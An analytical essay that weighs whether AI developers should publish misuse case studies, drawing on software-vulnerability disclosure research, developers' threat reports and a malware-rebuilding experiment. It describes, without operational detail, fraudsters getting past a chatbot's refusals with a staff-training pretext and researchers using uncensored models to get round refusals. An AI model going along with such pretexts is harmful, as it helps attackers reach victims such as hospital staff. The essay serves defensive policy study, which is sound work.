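# Should AI developers publish detailed case studies of how their models are misused?

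## What a misuse report contains and who can use it

A misuse case study is an AI developer's published account of one person or group that used its model to do harm. Several of the largest developers now publish collections of these accounts a few times a year. They cover threat actors, the security industry's term for people or groups that carry out or attempt attacks, fraud or other hostile operations, such as state hackers, romance scammers, propagandists and spyware vendors. A case study usually describes what the actor wanted from the model, how the actor used it and what the developer did to stop it. If the evidence allows, it also includes an attribution, which is a judgement of who was behind the operation.

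A developer knows things about the misuse of its model that hardly anyone else knows. Someone who receives a fraudulent email sees only the email, but the company whose model drafted it may have the conversation in which the fraudster planned the scheme. Publishing details from that record could help hospitals, banks and rival AI companies protect themselves, but it could also teach other fraudsters. Whether it helps more than it harms depends on what the developer publishes and who reads it.

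Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, responds to misuse. Investigators find suspicious activity, establish what the actor did, attribute it if they can, and ban the accounts. They then use the findings to improve the company's safeguards, which are the refusals, automatic filters, monitoring and bans that limit misuse. Finally, the company shares findings with governments, partners and the public, but only "when relevant".

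### Who publishes

The first of these reports came out on 14 February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) described, in one sentence each, five hacking groups whose accounts the company had closed. Two were linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), published the same day, covered the same five groups at length. Microsoft's analysts had found the activity by watching infrastructure they already associated with known hackers, and had reported it to OpenAI.

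The groups used the models for modest tasks: background research, translation, debugging, and drafting phishing messages, which trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4, then its leading model, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking. Microsoft had seen no significant attack that relied on the models, but published its findings anyway to expose early moves by well-known groups.

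OpenAI published its first report on propaganda, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), on 30 May 2024 and has continued the series since. Google followed in January 2025 with an analysis of how hackers and scammers used its Gemini model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) updated that analysis in November, and the group published another edition in February 2026. The May edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), combined evidence from Gemini with the casework of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025, followed by *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in September 2026. By then the findings were no longer modest. In most of the hacking operations that Anthropic described, AI carried out or coordinated steps of the attack itself.

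Meta only partly belongs to this group. It has reported on influence operations and other abuse of its social networks since 2017, but in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded no comparable reports on its frontier AI models. That changed in August 2026, when Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) included a section on attempts to use the Meta AI assistant for hacking.

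Other large developers appear to publish no such reports. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, compared nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found no misuse reports from France's Mistral or from Elon Musk's xAI, which has promised "public transparency" about its risk policies without saying whether that includes misuse. For the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, it listed only their legal duties under 2023 rules to report users' misuse to the Chinese authorities. For Google, it found the January 2025 analysis but missed all the later editions, so it may also have missed reports from xAI or Mistral.

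A few companies therefore supply most of what outsiders know about misuse. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) takes its types of language model misuse by criminals and state hackers from the reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that tracks what developers disclose, found that a few companies lead on sharing information while the rest lag, and that the prevalence of harm from AI remains unknown.

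### One phishing case at five levels of detail

Misuse reports vary widely in how much they reveal. In an invented case, three fraudsters open nine accounts with a chatbot and use it to write emails in fluent Portuguese to the staff of several hospitals. The emails pose as messages from a payroll company and link to a copy of the payroll login page. When the model refuses some requests, the fraudsters get around the refusals by presenting the work as a staff-training exercise. The developer notices, connects the nine accounts and bans them. It could then publish a report at any of five levels of detail.

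| Level | What the developer would print |
|---|---|
| Totals | It banned 4,100 accounts for fraud this quarter. |
| Narrative | A small group, probably after money, posed as a payroll company to steal the passwords of Portuguese-speaking hospital staff. It used nine accounts, all now banned. |
| Techniques | The group had the model adapt messages to each recipient's job, copy a login page, and treat the requests as staff training. |
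| Indicators of compromise | The addresses of the fake websites and of the senders, and the digital fingerprints of the files. |
| Prompts or code | The requests word for word, the model's replies, and the source code of the fake page. |

A hospital can do nothing with the total. Another AI company can use it as a rough benchmark, since a company that bans far fewer fraudsters per million users may be missing some. Governments and the public gain more, because counts are the only level of detail that bears on how common misuse is, and copycats learn nothing from them. But counts are easy to over-read. Meta reported that nearly 92% of the prompts flagged by its hacking filter over about a month involved developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and about 1% concerned evading detection. These are shares of what one filter caught, and Meta gave no figure for how many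 prompts that was. Meta took the pattern as consistent with AI bringing less skilled people into hacking, but curious students and honest security researchers also ask for exploit code, and readers can't tell these groups apart from the percentages.

Aggregate data can also support analysis. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separated its high-risk actors from the low-risk ones. No single case could support that conclusion, and publishing it doesn't expose any particular operation.

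The hospital's security officer learns from the narrative that people like her colleagues are targets, and she can warn the payroll office. The other AI company learns what sort of customer to look for, a government gets a lead and an attribution to test, and the public gets a story it can understand. OpenAI favours this form. The case studies in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) have names such as "Date Bait" and "False Witness" and read as accounts of operations. The copycat gets an idea for a target, but in the payroll case it helps little, because fraudsters have posed as employers and their suppliers for years. A scheme that nobody had thought of would help the copycat more.

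Descriptions of techniques, meaning ways of carrying out one step of an attack, mainly help the other AI company. Its engineers can check whether the staff-training pretext works on their own model and train a filter to catch it. The hospital can change its procedures, for instance by requiring a second proof of identity at login, so that a stolen password is no longer enough. Government analysts can compare cases across companies if everyone uses the same vocabulary, which is why Microsoft proposed nine technique labels in 2024 for MITRE's public catalogues of attackers' methods. The general reader gains little. The copycat may learn a pretext that worked, depending largely on how the report is worded. Microsoft's label "LLM-supported social engineering" is too broad to instruct anyone, but a sentence naming the exact pretext might save a fraudster several evenings of trial and error.

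Indicators of compromise are concrete traces of an attack, such as email addresses and websites, that others can search for in their own systems. Given a list of them, the hospital's technicians can search their mail logs the same afternoon to find out who clicked. Another AI company can look for the same email addresses among its own customers, which is worth doing because, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, a threat actor may use different models for different parts of the work. Police can ask a court to seize the websites. The public gains almost nothing from the list, and the same is true of a copycat, who has no use for someone else's exposed server. The original fraudsters benefit a little, since they can see from it which of their assets defenders have found.

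Meta posts indicators from its influence-operation cases in a public repository. Security researchers have come to expect indicators, so some objected when Anthropic left them out of its November 2025 report. Indicators also become outdated. One espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 report had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product recognised it, so a published fingerprint of the malware would soon have stopped matching it.

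The last level is the prompts and code themselves. Another AI company could replay the conversation against its own model and find out within minutes whether it has the same weakness. Prosecutors could use the transcript as evidence, though they hardly need it published. Outsiders could also check whether the developer has described the case fairly, which none of the other levels allows. The hospital would learn little beyond what it had already learned from the indicators. But the copycat could use the transcript unchanged on any model whose developer has not yet fixed the weakness.

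The choice is therefore about which details to publish rather than how many. A server address is more specific than a technique but less useful to a copycat. In the payroll case, a developer could reasonably publish every indicator and withhold the wording of the pretext.

### How much, when and to whom

People arguing about these reports often fail to separate a developer's decisions about whether to share information, with whom, and when. A critic who says a developer "withheld the indicators" may mean that nobody received them, that only selected partners did, or that everybody did but too late.

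Companies distinguish between what they share with defenders and what they publish. In its 2024 principles, Microsoft promises to "promptly notify" another AI provider when it sees a threat actor using that provider's AI, and to share the relevant data. It commits less firmly to informing the public, saying it will report the nature and extent of misuse "as appropriate". Anthropic says it shared intelligence on its 2026 cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, so readers can't treat the published text as a full record of what defenders received. Chinese law requires companies to inform the authorities but doesn't require them to tell anyone else.

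Publication delays matter most for information that goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the earliest cases were published about nine months after they were disrupted. That delay may do little harm to a narrative or a lesson about techniques, but it would make publishing the address of a fake payroll page nearly pointless.

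In the invented case, the developer might send the indicators to the hospitals and the payroll company within hours, send the prompts to other AI companies within days, and publish the narrative once the pretext has stopped working. Giving a summary to everyone and the sensitive details only to vetted readers is known as tiered access. Its supporters tend to overlook that someone has to choose the vetted readers, and that a small clinic or a new AI company is unlikely to be among them.

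### Weighing attack against defence

A developer still needs a way to judge whether a given disclosure does more good than harm. The most developed attempt at a general answer is *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), written after OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics of that decision borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly publish software flaws after warning the maker. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments also hold for AI. They wrote about scientific research, but the factors they list apply to misuse reports with little change.

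The first is counterfactual possession, meaning that an attacker or a defender would have had the knowledge without the publication. An attacker might discover it alone or hear it from other attackers, and the more likely that is, the less harm publication adds. Likewise, publication helps defenders less if they would have learned the same thing anyway. Misuse reports do rather well on this count because at least one attacker has already used the technique, whereas the hospital and the rival AI company have no access to the developer's logs and might never work out what happened.

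The next factor is whether readers can absorb and apply what is published. This depends on whether the relevant people read it, whether it contains enough to act on, and whether knowledge meant for one side is useful to the other. For example, a description of how a filter catches fraud can show people how to evade it. Defenders, too, fail to use what is published. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, from the advisory firm Forrester, argues that security chiefs could act on AI companies' misuse reports but that too many treat them as "background noise".

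Three further factors concern only the defence: how many people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it can be spread. Software flaws favour the defence on all three. Programmers can often write a patch, a change that removes the flaw, within weeks, and automatic updates carry it to users. The measured effects of publishing such flaws are mixed, however. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software with a case from 2003, when a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks one by one all over the world. Their extreme case is the design of a uranium centrifuge, which helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour protect itself.

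Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to resemble flaws in locks more than flaws in software, because so much of it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do net harm to security in "a significant fraction of cases".

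The payroll case involves weaknesses on both sides of that line. Hospital workers will go on trusting messages about their pay, and retraining them is slow and never complete. But each AI company can fix the weakness in its own model for all users at once. By these criteria, the case for telling other developers about the pretext is the strongest, and the case for telling everybody is much weaker.

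The framework also implies which attackers gain most from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe show this with a pair of curves, but a simple product conveys the idea. Let *a* be the chance that an actor could use the published knowledge, and *d* the chance that the same actor would have obtained it anyway. If the two are independent, the probability that publication gives the actor knowledge they can use and would otherwise have lacked is *a* × (1 − *d*). With invented values, a novice (*a* = 0.1, *d* = 0) gains 0.1, an expert (*a* = 1, *d* = 0.95) gains 0.05, and an actor of middling ability (*a* = 0.7, *d* = 0.2) gains 0.56. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone", where actors are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to have found it themselves.

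The zone depends on the kind of knowledge published. Working code raises *a* for people with almost no skill and so extends the zone downwards. This is the main objection to publishing at the fifth level. An insight that only a few experts could have had lowers *d* even for strong actors and extends the zone upwards. Unlike in 2020, a copycat who reads a misuse report can now ask a language model to help apply it, and Anthropic concluded from its 2026 cases that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. If so, *a* has risen for novices at every level of detail, and even a bare description of a technique is less safe to publish than it was.

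Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave one common argument out of the calculation. Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing, or that the existing literature already contains most of it. Every group can say this about every other, so they all publish, and each excuse comes true only because the others acted on it. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This question gives developers as much reason to avoid silence as to avoid disclosure. A developer that publishes no misuse reports because OpenAI and Google already warn the world is relying on the same reasoning, and if every developer did so, there would be no warnings.

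Their exclusion seems right for setting a policy but too strict for judging a single document. Attackers already have access to published knowledge, and a developer that ignored this would overestimate the harm of repeating it. In the payroll case, the developer should probably check what others have published about the staff-training pretext before deciding whether to print it, and leave the field-wide question for when it sets a rule for future cases.

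## What happened when software flaws were published

People in software security have argued for decades over whether to publish the details of vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that let an attacker do something its owner did not intend. Software security is also one of the few fields where researchers have counted the attacks that followed publication. Someone who finds a vulnerability can tell everyone, tell only the people able to fix it, or keep quiet, which is much the same choice an AI developer has when it finds misuse of its model.

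### From secrecy to deadlines

Software vendors long preferred secrecy. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has collected reports of flaws since 1988, mostly held back its public advisories until the vendor had a patch. Researchers who lost patience with slow vendors turned to full disclosure, publishing a flaw to everyone at once, whether or not a patch existed. Many posted to a mailing list called Bugtraq, sometimes with working exploit code, as Arora, Nandkumar and Telang describe in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006). Supporters said publicity forced vendors to act, while opponents said it left users defenceless.

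In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) used Bugtraq to announce a compromise. It would pass each report to the vendor and publish the flaw 45 days later, whether or not the vendor had patched it. This is coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, usually with a deadline for publication. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training company, complained to Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", but conceded that CERT/CC could hardly please both camps.

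CERT/CC still has a 45-day deadline for publishing flaws. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows less time if attackers are already using a flaw and more if the remedy means changing a technical standard. The policy argues against a shorter deadline because large organisations already find 45 days tough, and against not publishing at all because frustrated researchers would publish flaws alone if no responsible body did. Before publication, CERT/CC also tells trusted parties who can help, often including vendors whose products don't have the flaw.

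Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details, and then changed the rule several times. In 2015, after it had exposed unpatched flaws in Apple and Microsoft products, it added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch on the way, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). In 2020 it tried waiting the full 90 days even when the vendor had patched sooner, partly to encourage more thorough patches, as ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reported. From 2021, under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, it published the details of a flaw patched within the 90 days 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. In July 2025 Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team named the vendor, the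 product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details.

AI prompted the largest change. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November 2026 that Project Zero would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not the vendor had fixed them. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero also dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow after a patch, because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. Silvanovich also attributed the change to workload, since the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and negotiating with vendors over each one is becoming unmanageable.

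The vendors that Project Zero consulted objected to an immediate cut to the deadline. They warned that attackers would receive unfixed flaws while vendors were still reorganising. They also said engineers would fix flaws with a Project Zero deadline ahead of worse ones that other people had reported, and that vendors with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero accepted enough of this to phase the change in over fourteen months.

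Anthropic, which uses its models to look for flaws in other people's software, followed three days later. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that other models can increasingly find the same flaws, so nobody can count on 90 days of secrecy.

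The two policies differ on points that also matter for misuse reports. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details, a delay that Silvanovich considers meaningless. Anthropic also sets its deadline by severity, whereas Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw does, not how likely attackers are to find it. Google and Anthropic both keep a seven-day limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the pace of AI can't override a process built on human trust.

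### When an attack pays

Arora and colleagues modelled the attacker as someone out for profit. The attacker first pays for an exploit, by writing it or acquiring it. Each attempt then costs a little more, and it succeeds only if it reaches a machine that has the flaw and whose owner has not patched it. An attack is worth launching when:

attempts × (gain per success × share vulnerable × share unpatched − cost per attempt) > cost of the exploit

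As an invented example, suppose an exploit costs 30,000 and works on the 20% of machines that have a certain flaw. The attacker can make 10,000 attempts at a cost of 1 each and gains 50 from each success. Before anyone has patched, the average attempt brings in 50 × 0.2 = 10, so the attacker makes 90,000 after the cost of the attempts and 60,000 after also paying for the exploit. Once 60% of the vulnerable machines have the patch, the average attempt brings in only 4. The attacker then makes 30,000 after the cost of the attempts, which just covers the exploit, and any further patching makes the attack a loss.

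The price of the exploit therefore decides how far patching has to go:

| Cost of the exploit | Profit before anyone patches | Patched share at which attacks stop paying |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | −30,000 | Attacks never pay |
| 30,000 | 60,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | 80% |
| Nothing | 90,000 | 90% |

Publishing a flaw can help both attackers and users. More attackers learn that the flaw exists, and a detailed publication makes the exploit cheaper, which can make attacks profitable for more people. But users also learn of the flaw and can patch it or take precautions. If users patch 2% of the vulnerable machines a day, attacks with the 30,000 exploit stop being profitable after 30 days. If someone posts working code for free, attacks stay profitable for 45 days at that same rate. Posting the code shortens the period of danger only if it also alarms users into patching more than 3% of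 the machines a day.

Where no patch exists, attacks remain worthwhile for attackers. Attacks can still stop if enough people take precautions, such as switching off the vulnerable feature, but in this example the share of vulnerable machines would have to fall from 20% to 8%. Arora and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from theory alone which effect is stronger, and then counted attacks.

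### Attacks on decoy computers

Arora and colleagues used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so attacks on them are easy to recognise. The honeypots ran on several operating systems and collected data in nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from a public catalogue and matched incoming traffic against known signatures of attacks on them. This let them compare attacks on a flaw while it was secret, after publication and after a patch.

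Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly before publication, jumped when the flaws were published, and then declined. Patching a flaw that the public had not known about also caused a spike in attacks, because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was published with a patch, compared with 40 days after one was published without a patch.

Keeping flaws secret did not fully protect users. The honeypots recorded 153 cases of attacks on a given flaw in a given period, and in 37 of them the flaw was still secret. Most of the users attacked through these secret flaws did not know about them.

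The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their timing. The simplest comparison shows publication adding 0.74 attacks per machine per day, but that figure appears to include a sign error. Between two periods in January 2003, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but the paper's table lists the change as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign lowers the average effect of publication to about 0.25 and eliminates the benefit that the same table shows from patching a known flaw.

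The regressions don't depend on that table, but their results conflict. In one, publication is associated with about 0.11 more attacks a day and a patch with a further 0.17. Another, which accounts for the time since publication and since the patch, implies that patching a known flaw prevents about 31 attacks a day. The size of that estimate is hard to believe, because the honeypots logged fewer than one attack per flaw per day on average.

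The study's design has other limits. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few frequently attacked ones account for much of the result. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and they record attempts without showing the damage a real owner would have suffered. The study is decent evidence that publication brings attacks forward and that they later fade, but it can't show whether users ended up better off.

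### Attacks on 960 firms

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared flaws that came out through full disclosure with flaws whose finders had told vendors first. They matched a national database of flaws with 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of the paper.

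Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms. It also raised the risk that a firm not yet attacked would be attacked on any given day. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because attackers who started sooner also stopped sooner. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier version of the study, had found a slight fall in total volume, so any effect on volume is probably small.

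In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra warned against treating their result as a case for limited disclosure. They reasoned that attackers drop a method when it no longer works, so an earlier end to the attacks implies that defenders responded earlier. That inference from the attackers' behaviour is plausible, but attackers might also stop because they have already broken into most of the machines they could reach, in which case an early end would not be reassuring. Arora and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their model.

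The same total can also hurt different people. A firm that can respond within days loses little when attacks come sooner, and may gain from their ending sooner, but one that takes months gets the early attacks without the protection. Ransbotham and Mitra expected weaker and poorer groups to bear more of the burden. Their sample probably understates the problem, since all 960 firms were paying a security company to watch their networks.

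Full disclosure also had a larger effect in periods when many other flaws were coming out, which Mitra and Ransbotham took as a sign that attackers may exploit times when defenders are busy. If so, making many disclosures at once does harm that is missed when each is judged alone. This matters more now than in 2007, given Project Zero's several flaws a week, and a developer that releases a year's misuse cases in one document might consider it too.

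Both studies deal more with the news that a flaw exists than with working code that exploits it. Arora and colleagues found no clear effect from the availability of exploit code, but with only 44 attacked flaws they had little chance of detecting one. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, an industry study of flaws published from 2017 to 2020, used data from nearly 500 organisations. It found that exploited flaws with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much exploitation as those without, and that attacks began 98 days earlier on average when the code came out before the patch.

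Some of that gap must exist because people choose to write exploits for the flaws most worth attacking. The comparison is stronger evidence against the main argument for releasing code early, which is that it scares organisations into patching. Organisations took about 10 days longer to fix flaws whose exploits came out first, and detection signatures for those flaws also arrived later. In the invented example above, free code was worth posting only if it sped up patching by half, but Cyentia found no speed-up. These discouraging results are the closest software evidence on publishing the prompts and code from a misuse case.

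### Pressure on vendors

The best argument for publishing flaws is that it makes vendors release patches sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC with a commercial database of flaws to measure how long vendors took to release patches. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing its patch on any one day, disclosure would raise that to about 5%, and the expected wait would fall from 50 days to about 20.

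Vendors also responded faster when the disclosure came from CERT/CC. Telang and Wattal (2005) found that vendors lose market value after a flaw in their products is announced, which gives them a financial motive to care. In an earlier theoretical paper, Arora, Telang and Xu (2004) concluded that neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure is best, and that a well-chosen deadline can push a vendor to patch in time. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline and Project Zero's 90-day deadline both rely on that mechanism.

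The 2010 study measured the release of patches, but a patch protects nobody until somebody installs it. Vendors also warned Project Zero that some of them would give up if a deadline was impossible to meet, which suggests that pressure works only on vendors with enough staff to respond. Eric Rescorla (2004) argued that finding flaws improves software too little to justify the harm of disclosing them. That was reasonable when a flaw might otherwise have stayed hidden for years, but it is much harder to defend if AI will find the flaw for someone else within weeks.

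### Where misuse differs from a software flaw

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tried to explain why computer scientists distrust secrecy while soldiers depend on it. He argued that whether to disclose depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and that secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden pit is less likely to stop the tenth intruder than the first if intruders can return, learn from each attempt and talk to one another. People who attack widely sold software can do all three, so hiding its weaknesses achieves little.

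A public chatbot closely resembles widely sold software under Swire's test. A fraudster can easily try one pretext after another and learn something from each refusal. But these attempts run on the developer's computers, so the developer may notice and ban the fraudster before one works. Someone who tests an exploit on their own copy of a program leaves no such trace. A weakness in a hosted model is therefore likely to stay secret somewhat longer than a flaw in software. This doesn't apply to downloadable models, which people can probe on their own computers.

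The clearest advantage of a hosted model is that when its developer closes a gap in the safeguards, the fix reaches every user at once. With other software, organisations take roughly 22 days to deal with flaws in Google and Microsoft products, according to Cyentia, and more than 900 to reach the same point with Linux or SAP. The harm that Arora and colleagues and Mitra and Ransbotham worried about occurs mostly while attackers know of a flaw and many users have not yet patched it. For its own model, a developer can avoid most of that period by making the repair before publishing. However, the repair may be less complete than a software patch. A filter that catches the staff-training pretext from the payroll case might miss the same request presented as a school project.

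The comparison with software flaws is weaker still when other companies' models have the same gap. Each patched machine leaves an attacker with one fewer victim. But in the payroll case, the model is the fraudsters' tool and the hospital is their target. If five chatbots accept the pretext and four of them close the gap, the fraudsters can still use the fifth. The four fixes raise the fraudsters' costs without reducing the number of victims they can reach. With the numbers used earlier, if switching to the fifth chatbot costs an extra 10,000, the profit falls from 60,000 to 50,000 and the attack still goes ahead.

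Most of the protection then arrives only when every useful model has been fixed, so warning rival developers before the public matters more than the software studies would suggest. CERT/CC's habit of warning even unaffected vendors is a good precedent. Downloadable models limit what any warning can achieve, because a developer can release a safer version but can't fix the copies people already have. The weakness can't be fully patched if one of those copies is capable enough for the misuse.

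A way of deceiving people has no patch either. The software equivalent is a published flaw that the vendor never fixes, and such flaws drew the most attacks in the regression that Arora and colleagues preferred. Hospitals can still take precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, which lowers the share of vulnerable targets. But each hospital has to adopt them separately, and the small ones will probably be last. Publishing a familiar trick may still persuade some hospitals to act. If the trick is new, the software evidence favours telling likely victims what to change without explaining how to carry out the trick.

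The evidence on pressure is the least applicable to AI misuse. Disclosure deadlines exist because the person who finds a software flaw usually doesn't work for the company that has to fix it, and can embarrass that company by publishing. When a developer discovers misuse of its own model, it is also the company that has to fix the problem. Outsiders rarely have the conversations, so they usually can't set the developer a deadline or publish in its place, and the developer can leave out any case that makes its safeguards look poor. This applies equally to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Publication can still put pressure on rivals with the same weakness, but only if it describes the weakness in enough detail for customers or journalists to test for it. That much detail may also be enough for someone to copy the misuse.

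Developers could measure the effects of their reports. The 2006 study needed decoys because nobody could watch every attack on the internet, but a developer can search its own logs. It could count how often people tried a pretext in the months before and after a report described it, and compare the change with that for pretexts it had kept secret. This would miss anyone who tried the pretext on another company's model, so several developers would have to do the count together.

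The usual 90-day deadline is also wrong for misuse cases, because it applies to flaws that, as far as anyone knows, attackers have not yet used. In a misuse case, somebody has already used the weakness, so it is more like a flaw under active attack, for which Google and Anthropic allow seven days. If other companies' models may share the weakness, seven days is a sensible target for telling their developers, and publication can wait until those developers have fixed it.

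## Rebuilding malware from a published report

Security companies have long published detailed analyses of the malware they find, and a reader can now give one to an AI model and ask it to recreate the malware. In September 2025, staff at the security company Trend Micro tried this with their own analyses. *How ‘Vibe-Coded’ Copycat Attacks Could Muddy the Cyber Waters* (Williams, 2025) traces the idea to the team's everyday use of AI for quick prototypes. Robert McArdle, who directs Trend Micro's forward-looking threat research, had noticed that more detailed specifications produced better programs, and it then occurred to him that many published papers are in effect specifications for malware.

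### What the model produced

*Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, by Flores, Huq and colleagues, describes a test of whether an AI could rebuild malware from a published report. "Vibe coding" means having an AI write a program from a plain description. The team gave Trend Micro's published analysis of tools used by Earth Alux, an espionage group, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 through a coding assistant called Cline. The model wrote code that imitated how the malware communicated, how it first got into a computer and how it stayed there. The team then had the code regenerated in a second programming language. The copy resembled the original as far as the published analysis described it.

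The code was unfinished. Flores and colleagues wrote that completing it still took technical expertise, while McArdle told journalists that it needed only "a little bit of tweaking". We can't tell from the experiment which description is fairer, because the team reported no success rate and no estimate of the time saved. They also didn't report testing the code against a realistic target or a security product. The most serious gap is that they didn't compare the result with what Claude produced from the same request without the analysis. Claude's training data may already have included a good deal about this kind of malware, so nobody can tell how much the analysis contributed.

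It is also unclear how much safeguards hindered the work. Flores and colleagues named Claude and said it "readily" began writing the code, but added that uncensored models, which anyone can download, made it trivial to get around refusals. heise's *Vibe malware* reported that the team had used unrestricted models. Better safeguards at Anthropic might have stopped the work if Claude did all of it, but would have made less difference if a downloaded model did part of it.

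This test by defenders showed only that criminals could use AI this way, but some coverage reported that they already were. ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* attributed that claim to Trend Micro's research. The claim is plausible, since McArdle had seen criminals discuss AI coding on their forums, and leaked chats from the Conti ransomware gang show its members discussing security companies' posts. But the experiment offers no evidence that criminals had combined reading such posts with AI coding.

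### What the authors concluded

Flores and colleagues concluded that the benefits to defenders "significantly outweigh" the risk of publishing. They listed benefits such as better detection and faster incident response but did not measure them. A company that sells security products also has its own reasons to publish research. McArdle was more cautious in the interview with Williams, saying that publication "probably" still helps defenders more than attackers.

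Their advice on detail is more useful than their verdict. McArdle argued that a report should tell people that an attack is happening and what they need to defend themselves, but often doesn't need to explain the attacker's code from start to finish. He suspected that analysts sometimes include such explanations to show off. Flores and colleagues also recommended that publishers test how a model might exploit their descriptions.

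McArdle was wary of moving the detail into private exchanges between companies. He said this would create a second class of defenders, because those who most need the information often have no partnership with a large vendor. Tim Chase of the security company Orca told Williams that attackers will share methods among themselves anyway, though he would limit some details about critical infrastructure to verified participants. Chase's first point is weaker for a misuse case study, because the developer and one group of attackers may be the only people who know the method.

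### Copies and attribution

Imitation also makes it harder to tell who was behind an attack. Attackers planted false clues long before AI, and suspected North Korean hackers have put Russian text in their malware. An imitator can now use a detailed analysis to reproduce another group's tools and habits with little effort. heise judged that this kind of copying would appeal more to groups that want to mislead investigators than to beginners.

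Trend Micro recommends linking the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims before naming a culprit. McArdle said an investigator who matches only files will now be wrong much more often. AI developers are in a somewhat better position because they can also see accounts and conversations. They can still be fooled if they connect cases mainly by technique, and imitators can learn from the developers' own reports which techniques belong to which group. A developer could name the group and describe its aims but withhold the small habits that identified it, though outsiders would then find the attribution harder to check.

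McArdle expects AI-written malware to repeat behaviour that the model has seen before, so a tool that detects the original malware by its behaviour may also detect a copy. A report that helps someone imitate an attack may therefore also help organisations detect the imitation, but only if they acted on the report.

### How much a description helps

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) makes the missing comparison for software flaws, testing GPT-4 on 15 known flaws with and without their public descriptions. GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws (87%) with the descriptions and one (7%) without them, where a flaw counted as exploited if any of five attempts worked. Single attempts with the description succeeded 40% of the time. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases but could exploit only one of them, so the descriptions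 seem to have helped with more than finding the flaw. The percentages are rough because the test covered only 15 flaws. GPT-4 could also search the web, where a description may have led it to further material.

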